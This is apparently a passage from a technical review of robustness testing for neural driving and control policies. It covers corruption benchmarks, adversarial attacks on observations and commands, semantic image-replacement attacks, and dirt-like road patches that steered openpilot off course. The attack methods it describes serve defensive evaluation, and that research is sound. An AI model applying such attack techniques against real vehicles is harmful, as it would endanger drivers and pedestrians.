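Corruptions must also be computed fast enough to keep up with the simulator. The benchmark's two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, produce 20 and 30 frames per second, so at the higher rate a new frame arrives every 33.3 ms. If a corruption takes longer than that to compute, the network steers from an outdated image. The car may then leave the road because of the delay, as the invented lane keeper did, even if the network can handle the corrupted image. Lambertenghi and colleagues timed each corruption 250 times. Most took under 10 ms, but zoom blur took 95.6 ms, or nearly three frames, so they excluded it, leaving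 32 types. They assumed that the network's own computing time was negligible and timed the corruptions on one consumer processor, so other corruptions might cause the same problem on a slower computer.

### Results on ten roads

DAVE-2 is a convolutional network. Its first layers slide small filters across the image to pick out features such as lane edges, and its later, fully connected layers turn these features into commands. The benchmark version controls both steering and throttle, and its task is to keep to the right lane at the highest possible speed. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe three convolutional and five fully connected layers. They may have swapped the numbers, because a later paper, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026), used a DAVE-2-style network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers to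 drive a full-size car under many of the same camera corruptions.

Each simulator had its own trained network, which was tested on ten roads, from straight to winding. On clean images, the car completed all ten roads in both simulators. Each corruption was tested at five severity levels on every road, for a total of 50 runs per simulator. The results below include the worst cases from each simulator.

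| Corruption | Success in Udacity | Success in Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|
| Image translation (shifting the whole picture) | 20% | 64% |
| False colour | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Phase scrambling | 56% | 46% |
| Increased saturation | 68% | 46% |
| Image scaling | 70% | 46% |
| Contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Impulse noise (scattered dark and bright pixels) | 96% | 100% |
| Zigzag lines | 100% | 100% |

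Across all corruptions, the car completed 74% of its runs in Udacity and 85% in Donkey Car. Zigzag lines caused no failures in either simulator, although Lambertenghi and colleagues write that every corruption exposed failures. The lines did make the driving less steady. In Udacity, jitter (the rate of change of cross-track error divided by lane width) rose from 2.83% on clean images to 17.4%.

The poor result for translation may not be entirely due to a flaw in the network. If the image shifts sideways, the lane appears in the wrong place, and a controller that follows the image correctly will drive off centre, as the invented lane keeper did with a false position reading. The validity check doesn't detect this problem because a person can still read a shifted image.

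The success rate also combines very different kinds of failure. All 38 failures under false colour in Udacity were lane departures, while all 27 under increased saturation in Donkey Car were timeouts. A car that drives too slowly to finish within 200 seconds is less dangerous than one that drives off the road.

Averages over five severity levels can hide a sudden drop in performance. The results table has a column headed "Std" with values of up to 258, although the standard deviation of five percentages can't exceed 55. The values match ten times the variance in the number of roads completed at each level. Combined with the success rate, they often leave only one possible set of counts. With increased saturation in Donkey Car, the car completed 10, 10, 3, 0 and 0 of the ten roads, presumably in order of severity. Sharpening in Udacity has an average success rate of 60%, but the counts were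 10, 10, 9, 1 and 0, so the network coped almost perfectly up to some level and then failed on almost every road.

The time column also lists average times for successful Udacity runs of 220.7 seconds under scaling and 323.8 seconds under translation, which is impossible if every run that reaches 200 seconds counts as a failure.

The benchmark also includes a model-level test of SegFormer, a different network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Its score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of each class, divided by their combined area. Impulse noise cut this score from 0.66 to 0.41, one of the two worst results, but barely affected lane keeping. Snow left the score at 0.64 but was the third most harmful corruption for lane keeping in Udacity. The networks, tasks and images all differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the closed loop, but it does suggest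 that testers shouldn't use a ranking from one vision task to choose the corruptions for another.

### Why the simulators disagree

Lambertenghi and colleagues attribute the difference between the simulators mainly to how the cars move. Udacity computes the friction between wheels and road, while Donkey Car uses a kinematic model, which calculates the next position directly from the commands and the current motion. Friction might well make a steering error harder to correct. Vehicle dynamics are also a well-known weakness of simulators. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) lists 37 studies on the realism of vehicle dynamics or actuation.

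Friction can't easily explain the whole pattern, however. If Udacity's car were just harder to control, it would have done worse under nearly every corruption. It did worse in 23 of the table's 33 rows (saturation has two rows), but Donkey Car did worse in eight. Changing the contrast caused 5 failures in Udacity and 24 in Donkey Car. The simulators also differ in their graphics and frame rates, and each had its own trained network. One network may have learned to rely on colours or edges that the other ignored. All of these differed at once, so the experiment can't show which matters most. Training several networks in each simulator would show how much of the disagreement comes from training alone, and swapping the vehicle model while keeping the graphics would isolate the effect of friction.

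Ranking the 33 rows by success rate gives a correlation of about 0.58 between the simulators, so the results agree to some extent. Nine corruptions reduced success by less than ten percentage points in both simulators, although Lambertenghi and colleagues count eight. Agreement is weakest for the most harmful corruptions, which matter most to a safety engineer. None of the three most harmful in Udacity is among the three most harmful in Donkey Car.

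A success rate of 30% under snow therefore describes one network in one simulator with one snow filter. Relying on the milder result would be risky, since *Mind the Gap!* (2021) found that image corruptions caused more frequent and generally more severe failures on a small physical Donkey Car than in simulation. A developer could instead investigate a failure in either simulator, without treating success in both as proof of safety.

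### What fifty runs can rule out

Even within one simulator, a perfect score leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 runs is (1 − p)^50. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

At 95% confidence, 50 successful runs rule out only failure rates above about 6% per run. Clean runs in Udacity lasted 97 seconds on average, so a car that failed about once every half hour of driving could still pass all 50. Ruling out failure rates above 1% would take 299 runs without a failure.

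A single severity level has only ten runs, which raises the limit to 26%. The same limit applies to the perfect score on clean images if the car drove each of the ten roads once.

The runs probably weren't independent either. Low-pass filtering, speckle noise and an overlay of detected edges each caused six failures in Udacity. For each, the "Std" values imply one failure at four of the levels and two at the other. The simplest explanation is that the car failed on the same difficult road at every level. If so, the five runs on that road provide little more information than one, and the effective sample size is closer to ten than 50. Testing on new roads would add more information than repeating runs on the old ones.

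Large differences are easier to establish than small ones. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for snow would be 18% to 45% in Udacity and 86% to more than 99% in Donkey Car. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, even with considerably fewer than 50 independent runs. A difference between 96% and 100%, however, is only two runs out of 50.

### Retraining on corrupted images

Lambertenghi and colleagues then tested whether training on corrupted images prepares a network for bad weather. They trained a new DAVE-2 on uncorrupted images of driving by a conventional control program that follows known points along the road. This network drove two new roads under the corruptions at all five levels, while the researchers recorded the commands the conventional program would have given. They trained the network on one pass through these recordings and compared it with the original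 on new roads in Udacity's simulated weather.

| Condition | Success before | Success after | Jitter before | Jitter after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 64% | 78% | 2.32% | 5.20% |
| Fog | 14% | 57% | 4.18% | 3.93% |
| Rain | 42% | 78% | 3.08% | 3.35% |
| Snow | 35% | 78% | 3.08% | 4.39% |
| Dark/overcast | 50% (printed as 5%) | 85% | 2.66% | 3.33% |

The 5% success rate printed for the original network in dark and overcast conditions is almost certainly a misprint for 50%. The network failed seven times in those conditions, and although Lambertenghi and colleagues report 15 test roads, every other success rate in the table fits 14. For example, the table gives 64% for five failures on clean roads, which would be 67% with 15 roads. The 5% also appears in their text and seems to be the source of their claim that retraining raised success by "up to 80%". With the correction, the gain in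 dark and overcast conditions is 35 percentage points, and the largest gains are 57 points, in two night-time conditions where success rose from 21% to 78%. SegFormer's score on clean images after retraining is also inconsistent, at 0.78 in the text but 0.718 in the table.

Retraining improved success in all eight conditions, but the reason is less clear. The recordings contained corrupted images, two new roads, and the right corrections for the network's own mistakes. Ordinary behaviour cloning may lack such corrections, which could improve driving in any weather. The rise from nine to eleven completed roads in clean conditions is consistent with this. Retraining another copy on clean images from the same two roads would have separated the effect of the corrupted images from that of the new roads and corrections.

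The results in rain are the best evidence that the network learned something general, because the 32 corruptions included filters for fog and snow but none for rain. In rain, the number of completed roads rose from six to eleven out of 14. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in eight. The improvement in fog, from two to eight roads, is harder to attribute to chance, but the network had been trained with artificial fog.

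The network also drove less smoothly after retraining. Its jitter on clean roads more than doubled, although Lambertenghi and colleagues call the increase in jitter "generally minimal". Part of the rise could be a selection effect, because they measure jitter only on completed roads and the retrained network completed two more. But if its jitter on the original nine hadn't changed, the two additional roads would have needed to average about 18% to account for the rise. More likely, the network became less smooth on easy roads, which passengers would notice every day, whereas they might rarely meet dense fog.

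### Moving rain and a search over roads

Most of the benchmark's corruptions treat every frame separately. Random noise changes from one frame to the next, and its effects on the steering may partly cancel, whereas a raindrop on the lens can hide the same part of the road for several seconds. Leonhard and colleagues therefore added moving corruptions. Some blend video clips of rain, snow or smoke into the camera image, with opacity rising from 20% to 100% with severity. Others simulate droplets that drift down the lens. The software can also estimate which pixels influence the network most and corrupt only those. It works with Udacity, Donkey Car and the urban driving simulator CARLA, and it limits processing time so that the simulation can run at 30 frames per second.

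Testing every combination of road, corruption and severity soon becomes too slow. Greedy testing, as Leonhard and colleagues call it, starts with a mild corruption and increases its severity until the car fails, then moves on to the next type. This finds the lowest severity level at which the car fails and skips the higher ones, so their effects remain unknown. A single difficult road could also end the series at level 1.

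Their other approach uses an evolutionary algorithm that varies the number and sharpness of bends together with the type and severity of corruption, and keeps the combinations that push the car furthest from the lane centre. The corruption types must be ranked by harmfulness so that a small step in the search leads to a corruption with a similar effect. Leonhard and colleagues derived this ranking from 2,450 scenarios, which covered 49 corruptions at five levels on ten roads, each made of eight 25-metre segments. They use one ranking even though the 2025 results differed so much between simulators. Contrast, for example, would be near the harmless end in Udacity and near the harmful end in Donkey Car. A poor ranking could slow the search or make it miss some failures, but the failures it did find would still be real.

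By default, a search takes up to 7,500 runs of 30 seconds each, or about 62 hours of simulated driving. It can find dangerous combinations that a fixed set of ten roads would miss. The share of runs that fail cannot be used to estimate how often the car would fail in ordinary use, because the algorithm is designed to favour difficult cases. Leonhard and colleagues describe the software but report no new success rates.

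### Noise with physical units

Severity levels can also have physical units if the controller receives measurements instead of images. Guan, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated Decision and Control*, tested a driving network whose inputs include the car's deviation from its planned path and the positions, speeds and headings of nearby vehicles. They added random noise at seven levels, from 0 (none) to 6, while the car turned left at an intersection. The car and road were real, but the other traffic was simulated. At level 6, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.102 m for the car's deviation from its path, 0.3 m for each position coordinate of the other vehicles and 8.4° for their headings. An engineer can compare these values with a sensor's specifications, which isn't possible with a severity level for fog.

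Up to level 3, the steering angle, acceleration, sideways speed and yaw rate hardly changed. Above that, the steering varied more and made the car sway. Guan and colleagues call the controller robust because these quantities stayed within a reasonable range, but they don't report failure counts and ran only one experiment per level. By the same calculation as before, one successful run is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%.

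The test was also easier because Guan and colleagues used white noise, which largely cancels out, as in the invented lane keeper, whereas a miscalibrated sensor can give the same position error throughout the turn. A separate program also helped the network by checking whether each command would lead to a collision within the next half second and replacing it if necessary.

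## Searching for the worst perturbation

An adversary is an algorithm that fits the perturbation to a particular controller to do the most harm a fixed budget allows, whereas a fog filter is the same for every controller. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, tested a simulated two-legged walker against random noise and an adversary with the same budget. The noise lowered its average return from 4,662 to 4,628, while the adversary lowered it to 336.

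### Why random noise misses the worst case

Suppose a steering network takes a 64-by-64 colour image as input, which has 12,288 values between 0 and 1. Raising any one value by x turns the steering by 0.001x rad, to the left for some values and to the right for others. If every value changes by 0.02 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the steering angle typically moves by √12,288 × 0.001 × 0.02, or about 0.002 rad. If an adversary chooses the directions so that all the effects add up, the angle moves by 12,288 × 0.001 × 0.02, or about 0.25 rad (14°). This is larger by a factor of √12,288, or about 111. For a controller with only eight inputs, the factor would be √8, or about 2.8.

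The effect of a perturbation also depends on its timing. In the invented lane keeper from the first section, cutting the heading gain k2 from 0.6 to 0.1 makes the car swing from side to side before settling. Suppose we then add steering errors of at most 0.01 rad. A random error that changes 20 times a second makes the car wander by about 4 cm (root mean square). A constant error makes it swing out to 0.33 m and settle 0.2 m off centre. But if the error changes sign every 2.3 seconds, in time with the car's own swing, each push adds to the last, and after about 14 seconds the car is more than 0.85 m off centre and out of its lane. With the original k2, the car hardly swings, so even the worst timing adds only about 2% to the offset from a constant error.

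### An adversary that chooses the observation

The usual formal model is the state-adversarial decision process, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020. At each step, the adversary replaces the true state s with an observation ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), such as all states within a distance ε of s. As with any input perturbation, the true state stays the same. If V^(π∘ν)(s) is the expected return of the controller π from s with this adversary in place, the controller's score is the lowest value over all permitted adversaries:

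min over ν of V^(π∘ν)(s).

For a fixed controller, finding this minimum is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The controller becomes part of the environment, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's reward.

Finding the best controller is harder, and there may not be one. Suppose a car is either left or right of the lane centre and has one chance to steer back. It scores 1 for steering the correct way and 0 otherwise, and the adversary can make the position reading show either side. A controller that follows the reading scores 1 without the adversary and 0 with it. To guarantee a score of 1 on the left, a controller has to steer right whatever the reading, but it then scores 0 on the right, so no controller is best in both states against the adversary. Steering at random gives an expected score of one half in both states, with or without the adversary. This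 protects against the adversary but halves the score when there isn't one.

Experimenters avoid this problem by averaging over starting states. In their theory, Li and colleagues also restrict B(s) to perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. A controller then exists that is the best both with and without the adversary, and they argue that the two goals therefore agree in most practical tasks. But the restriction excludes the cases in which the goals conflict, such as a reading that puts the car on the wrong side of the lane. Their experiments instead use a fixed ε for each task, which does not ensure that every perturbation of that size leaves the best action unchanged.

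### How attacks search and what they need to know

The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks: the environment, the observations, the rewards, the actions and the controller itself. Most work on finished controllers concerns observations.

The attack that needs the least computation uses the network's gradients to find which direction of change in each input value is harmful, then moves every value in its harmful direction at once. The adversary in the steering example did this, and it gives the worst case only if the network responds linearly. Iterated attacks take smaller steps and recalculate the gradients after each one, which usually finds worse perturbations when the network is nonlinear. Both need access to the network's weights, or to a copy that behaves similarly. They also tend to maximize only the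 change in the action at the current time step, which may not cause the most damage over the next minute, since the controller may recover.

An adversary trained by reinforcement learning can plan ahead. It doesn't need the controller's weights, but it has to train against the controller over many episodes and needs access to the rewards. Some attacks use reinforcement learning to choose which way to push the controller's action, then use gradients to find an input that does so. Attacks that change what an image shows, for example by removing a pedestrian, also need a model that can generate convincing images of the scene.

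A weak attack can make a fragile controller look robust. Li and colleagues' HalfCheetah controller, trained in the ordinary way, kept 88% of its return under random noise, 65% under an attack that used an estimate of future return, and 18% under one that changed its actions as much as possible. A learned adversary brought its return down to −213. Someone who tested only the first two perturbations would have reported a moderately robust controller. The lowest return that any attack finds is only an upper limit on the worst-case return, whereas a certificate gives a lower limit.

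Even a claimed certificate of robustness is worth testing with a different search. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, attacked networks that play Atari video games, including some trained with a defence certified for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. A search for the smallest change that alters the chosen action found one within this limit. A valid proof has no exceptions, so presumably the certificate didn't cover those inputs. Korkmaz tested whether the action changed, and a changed action doesn't necessarily lower the game score.

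Korkmaz also found that the perturbations that changed the defended networks' actions had broader, smoother patterns and less fine detail than those that worked on ordinary networks. The defence seems to have shifted the networks' sensitivity towards smooth patterns as well as reducing it. Fog and uneven light also change images smoothly, so a camera-based controller trained against pixel noise might conceivably do worse in fog, but Korkmaz didn't test that in these experiments.

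### What robustness costs in ordinary return

In adversarial training, the controller is trained against an adversary that adapts to it, to maximise the worst-case return from the formula above instead of the ordinary return. Training a robot against a force that pushes on its body follows the same principle.

Li and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on four simulated bodies: Hopper, HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker2d and the four-legged Ant. They trained all controllers with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They trained 17 controllers per method, reported the median one, and ran six attacks over 50 episodes each, with ε between 0.05 and 0.15 depending on the body. The table gives the average return without an attack, then under whichever attack lowered it most.

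| Body | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Adversarial training raised the worst result on every body but reduced the ordinary return by 32% to 72%. Li and colleagues attribute much of this loss to the way training searches for a good controller. Training improves the controller in small steps, each of which has to raise the objective. A strong adversary sharply lowers the objective for every fragile controller, including those between a mediocre robust controller and a better one, so the search stops at the mediocre one. Li and colleagues prove that adversarial training converges to a point where no small step helps, which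 may not be the best controller. In a problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting points led to a poor solution of this kind.

Their own method, BAR-PPO, uses a milder adversary that tries to change the controller's choice of action instead of minimising its return, and mixes in some ordinary training. Without an attack, it did better than ordinary training on Hopper and Walker2d, and 4% and 7% worse on the other two bodies. An older defence, SA-PPO, also beat ordinary training on Walker2d without an attack (4,875), although its worst result there was 997. These results suggest that much of the trade-off comes from how the controllers are trained and could be avoided. They don't refute the two-sided lane example, in which the adversary removes information that the controller needs.

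The share of return a controller keeps under attack can be misleading, because a controller that barely moves has little return to lose. Under the worst attack, the adversarially trained Ant controller kept 96% of its return, while BAR-PPO kept 56%. But BAR-PPO still earned more under its worst attack than the adversarially trained controller did with no attack.

The differences are also noisy. The adversarially trained Hopper controller averaged 2,101 without an attack and 3,156 under one of the attacks meant to lower its return. Also on Hopper, BAR-PPO's worst result is only 4% above SA-PPO's worst result of 1,286, and SA-PPO's returns under that attack had a standard deviation of 282.

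### Images that change their meaning

A limit on the change to each pixel is easy to calculate with, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning of a street scene has changed. Strong noise may leave a pedestrian clearly visible, while removing the pedestrian changes only a few pixels. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed SHIFT, an attack that changes what the image shows. It uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. They trained the model on recordings to predict the next frame from the preceding ones. During an attack, SHIFT steers the generation towards images that make the controller choose an action with a poor expected result in the true state. A second network keeps the images realistic.

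SHIFT-O starts from the true recent frames and changes some of the content, for example by deleting a pedestrian at a crossing. SHIFT-I starts from the frames the controller has already been shown and extends that false sequence, for example one in which the car has already passed the crossing. SHIFT-I's frames are consistent over time but can differ greatly from the real scene, so a single true frame would reveal the attack.

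Sun and colleagues compared these with other perturbations in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. As a defence, a diffusion model cleaned up the controller's input. Each result is an average over ten runs, and a similarity of 1 means the perturbed image is identical to the true one.

| Perturbation | Return | Actions changed | Similarity to true image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient, up to 1/255 per pixel | 30.0 | 3.5% | 0.997 |
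| Iterated gradient, up to 15/255 per pixel | 29.0 | 3.2% | 0.746 |
| Rotation by 1° | 27.2 | 26.9% | 0.824 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 0.999 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 0.990 |

Raising the pixel limit fifteenfold hardly increased the damage, because the defence removed most of the noise. SHIFT-O did more damage with images that were almost identical to the true ones by the usual measure. Keeping pixel changes small therefore doesn't guarantee that the scene's meaning stays the same.

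They also tested one undefended and five defended controllers in AirSim, a driving simulator. Without an attack, the undefended controller had a return of 40.3. When SHIFT-O altered every frame, the six controllers had returns between 0.9 and 20.8, and under SHIFT-I they had returns between 0.6 and 6.2. The main results don't include the defended controllers' returns without an attack, so their low returns may partly reflect poor driving even when they aren't attacked.

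Sun and colleagues' own results do not fully support their claim that the attack breaks all known defences and cuts returns by more than half. In Freeway, one defended controller scored 22.0 when SHIFT-O altered every frame, compared with 34.1 for an undefended controller without an attack. The defended controller scored 31.0 when SHIFT-O altered only the frames where the action mattered most, up to a quarter of the total.

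The attacker must know the controller and its defences, have a clean copy of the environment to practise in, see the true state in real time and be able to replace the camera image. Unlike pixel noise, the replaced images would also mislead a human looking at the same screen, who would drive on if every frame showed an empty crossing. No change to the steering network can recover a pedestrian who is missing from its only input. The controller would need another sensor or a way to check that the image is genuine.

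### Defences that did more harm than the attacks

Many simple defences filter the observation before it reaches the controller, without retraining. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested such filters on six controllers, three for Lunar Lander and three for highway driving. They combined each controller with four attack conditions (none and three gradient attacks) and eight defence conditions (none and seven filters). They ran each of the 192 resulting configurations for 600 episodes across five budgets ε from 0 to 0.05. They summarised each configuration by the area under the curve of return against ε, divided by the area without an attack or a defence, so a value of 1 means no overall loss of return.

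On the landing task, the most damaging attack on a capable undefended controller was the iterated gradient attack on SAC, which issues continuous commands. SAC scored 0.590 under this attack, and averaging the last three observations raised the score to 0.752. DQN, which picks from a short list of actions, scored 0.793 under the one-step attack without a defence. Adding a filter meant to detect attacks, which replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones, lowered DQN's score to −2.018, a far larger drop than the attack caused.

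On the highway, no attack lowered the undefended SAC controller's score. Averaging the observations cut the score to about 0.54, and the detector cut it to between 0.15 and 0.17. Mohan and colleagues nevertheless describe averaging as consistently strong. Averaging may have lowered the score because an average over three observations lags behind the current one, and the lane keeper in the first section could tolerate only limited delay.

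The good scores on the highway are weaker evidence than they look. The budget ε limits the change to each value for discrete actions, but the Euclidean length of the whole change for continuous actions. With 25 measurements and the same ε, the largest perturbation allowed for SAC is therefore only a fifth as long as the largest for DQN. The third highway controller scored exactly 1.000 in every printed combination of attack and defence. Perhaps it had learned to do much the same thing whatever it observed, which would make it perfectly robust but a poor driver.

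The attacks could also have been stronger. The iterated attack takes ten steps of ε/10 by default, so it reaches the full budget only if the harmful direction never changes. This may be why it did less damage to DQN on the landing task (0.848) than the one-step attack. The attacks also use only the controller's gradients, whereas an attacker who knew about the filter in front of the controller could take it into account. None of the attacks was trained by reinforcement learning, so the highway controllers were not tested against the type of adversary that brought Li and colleagues' walker down to 336.

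### Errors in the commands

An adversary can also leave the observation alone and alter the command. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let the machine execute a + δ instead of a, where no component of δ exceeds ε. Their training method avoids a separate adversary. It learns a second estimate of future return, which assumes that every later command will suffer the worst permitted error:

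Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[min over δ of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)].

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ and a′ are the next state and command, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The controller maximises a weighted mixture of the ordinary and worst-case estimates. When improving one would worsen the other, the method removes the conflicting part of each update.

The table shows results for TD3, a common method for continuous commands. "Full-size random" means every component of the error has the maximum size and a random sign. The worst case comes from an attack that uses an estimate like Q_adv, trained separately for each controller.

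| Body and training | No error | Full-size random | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, ordinary | 5,548 | 4,656 | 719 |
| Ant, with random errors | 5,330 | 4,360 | 2,130 |
| Ant, earlier adversarial methods | 705 | 411 | 56 |
| Ant, Nie and colleagues' method | 6,228 | 5,201 | 2,853 |
| HalfCheetah, ordinary | 9,745 | 7,661 | 2,941 |
| HalfCheetah, with random errors | 11,167 | 8,802 | 2,902 |
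| HalfCheetah, earlier adversarial methods | 1,461 | 1,357 | 676 |
| HalfCheetah, Nie and colleagues' method | 12,088 | 9,519 | 3,228 |

Full-size random errors are as large as the budget allows, so the drop from 4,656 to 719 on Ant comes entirely from choosing the errors' direction and timing. Random errors were more useful in training than in testing, roughly tripling Ant's worst-case return with little loss of normal performance, though they didn't help HalfCheetah's worst case. The trade-off was most severe for the earlier adversarial methods, from 2019, whose controllers hardly learned to run.

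Nie and colleagues' method gave the highest return in every column. On HalfCheetah, however, the improvement in the worst case is smaller than the standard error of either result. The controller ran better but was not more robust, since it kept 27% of its return under the worst attack, compared with 30% after ordinary training.

In *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025) applied the idea to lane keeping in the CARLA simulator. On snow, a car may turn less than the steering command specifies, and training against an adversary that alters the commands is meant to prepare the controller for this. The executed command was 90% the controller's and 10% the adversary's. During training, the researchers also lowered the tyre friction coefficient to 0.6, drew artificial snowflakes on the images and randomly removed lane markings. They then tested four controllers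 on 50 random routes with the friction coefficient lowered to 0.5.

| Controller | Tracking error (root mean square) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.42 m | 0.22 m |
| The same, with the adversary | 0.34 m | 0.17 m |
| With the adversary and a memory of earlier steps | 0.27 m | 0.14 m |
| With the adversary, steering directly from images | 0.23 m | 0.11 m |

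Only the comparison between the first two rows isolates the adversary's effect, a 19% reduction in error. The further gains came from changes to the network. Without results at other friction levels, we can't tell whether the adversary helps specifically on slippery roads or makes the car steadier everywhere. Aghdasian and colleagues also don't report how often the car left its lane. They describe the error as a measure of how closely the car follows the centreline, but their printed formula takes the difference between a predicted and a true position, which would measure how well the system estimates where the car is.

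They later trained the two more elaborate controllers further on real driving data and ran them on a small robotic car. The track had missing lane markings, artificial snow and patches of oil. They say the image-based controller followed the path more steadily and recovered better from disturbances, but give no figures.

### Patterns on the road surface

Most attacks on observations assume that someone can rewrite the sensor data inside the machine. A pattern on the road requires no such access, because it affects the camera in the same way as a real stain. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (USENIX Security), Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed road patches that look like dirt and tested them against openpilot, a lane-centring system that people use in production cars. They assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the system. Each steering error changes what the camera sees next, so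 they had to optimise a patch over a sequence of frames and work out how the view would shift as the car drifted.

In 80 scenarios based on recorded drives, the patches pushed the car off course more than 97.5% of the time, in less than 0.903 seconds on average, well below a typical driver's reaction time. Further tests used a simulator and a real car into which the researchers fed recorded effects of the attack. The attack led to a collision in every run, even with automatic emergency braking. These further tests show that the closed loop doesn't necessarily correct the error in time, although they didn't involve driving a car over a patch on a public road.

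### How rare are the worst cases?

One objection to this work is that the worst perturbations almost never happen by accident, which is true of pixel noise. In the steering example at the start of this section, random signs have less than a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of producing even a tenth of the worst-case effect. Camera noise won't produce such a combination in the lifetime of any fleet. If nobody is attacking the car, a controller that fails only under optimised pixel noise may be adequate, and fixing this would not be worth losing half of its ordinary performance.

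But the argument relies on thousands of independent changes that cancel, whereas a loose camera mount shifts the whole image at once. When a disturbance can vary in only a few ways, ordinary conditions can come close to the worst combination, as the constant position error did for the lane keeper. Sun and colleagues' results in Freeway support this. An unoptimised one-degree rotation of the image, which a knock to the camera could cause, changed 26.9% of the controller's actions, compared with 3.2% for optimised noise of up to 15/255 per pixel.

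The best evidence for the reply comes from Wang and Liu (2025). In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, they used the game Overcooked, in which two cooks make and serve soup in a small kitchen. They changed only the starting arrangement, adding up to three items, such as onions or dishes, on empty counters or in pots. All of these arrangements can arise in normal play. They compared items placed at random with items chosen by an attack that used the network's gradients.

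Random placement alone cut scores by 74% to 96%, depending on the layout, for controllers that had trained in the standard kitchens by playing both cooks themselves. A second group, trained first with a varied set of partners, lost between 36% and 95%. In one kitchen, the first group's average fell from 549.5 to 23.5 with random items and to 4.9 with optimised ones, so random placement accounted for most of the loss. These controllers had always started from the same tidy kitchen, which probably explains much of their fragility, and results from a two-dimensional game may not carry over to a robot in a real kitchen.

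RADIAL, a defence against small changes in input values, didn't solve the problem. In the same kitchen, it scored 303.5 without extra items and 39.7 with random ones. In their own method, Wang and Liu first train the controller to act in altered kitchens roughly as it did in the standard one, because a controller that never earns a reward has nothing to learn from. They then continue with reinforcement learning from a mixture of starting arrangements. The resulting controller scored 612.2 without extra items, 364.9 with random ones and 247.8 with optimised ones, so in this case training for robustness didn't reduce ordinary performance.

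The objection therefore applies to some searches much more than to others. For a lane keeper, a search over steering offsets, camera angles and lighting is more likely than a search over individual pixels to find failures that drivers will encounter. An operator would still need records from the road to estimate how often those conditions occur.

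## Changing the network's own weights

A controller's weights can also change. Networks usually train with 32-bit weights, which engineers may round to 16 or 8 bits to run the network on a small onboard computer. They may also prune the network by deleting weights that seem unimportant. Further training on new data changes every weight slightly, and a memory fault can change a single weight enormously. Researchers also alter weights deliberately to test how sensitive a controller is. If tiny changes ruin it, the controller may depend on exact weight values in a way that also makes it vulnerable to other disturbances.

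In the earlier example of 100 weights feeding one steering output, storing weights between −1 and 1 in 8 bits would change each weight by up to 0.0039. The steering could then be wrong by up to 0.39 rad. Random rounding errors typically add up to only about 0.023 rad when the neuron outputs are close to −1 or 1, but even an error of that size, if it stayed constant, would move the invented lane keeper nearly half a metre off centre.

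### Smooth training loss, erratic return

Engineers who train a controller by behaviour cloning usually watch the cloning loss, which measures how far the network's commands are from the expert's on recorded data. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* that this loss can fall steadily while the controller's return jumps up and down, even from one training update to the next.

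The researchers made imitation as easy as they could. The expert was itself a network, trained by reinforcement learning to make the simulated two-legged Walker2d walk. The imitator had the same type of architecture and learned from 1,000 recorded runs of 1,000 steps each. Both the expert and the simulator were deterministic. To test how small weight changes affect a good controller, the researchers moved its weights in small steps along two directions that training updates might take, and ran each altered controller 20 times. The return varied erratically between neighbouring weight settings, while the cloning loss changed almost linearly.

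Both can be true because the controller runs in a closed loop. For example, in the plant x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, an expert that issues no commands keeps x at its initial value of 1. Two imitators follow the rules u = 0.01x and u = −0.01x, and their single weights differ by only 0.02. Each makes an error of 0.01 on every recorded step, so their cloning losses are identical and tiny. After 1,000 steps, the first imitator has multiplied x by about 21,000, and the second has shrunk it almost to zero.

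Block and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct a plant and an expert for which changes to the controller with a slope of at most δ can reduce the return over H steps by an amount that grows at least as fast as

H·(e^(cHδ) − 1)

for some constant c, while the cloning loss grows no faster than Hδ². The plant in their proof is linear. A walking robot adds abrupt events such as falls, so a slight change in its weights can also push it past its balance point.

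Training keeps moving the weights around in this landscape because each update is based on a small random batch of data and is therefore noisy. Block and colleagues tried 278 variations of the training procedure. The oscillations persisted with other network sizes, with the usual forms of regularisation (penalties and restrictions meant to prevent overfitting), and with fresh data at every step. Larger batches and a rapidly decreasing learning rate helped, but they made training much slower.

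The most effective cheap remedy was to keep a running average of the weights:

average ← (1 − γ)·average + γ·(current weights).

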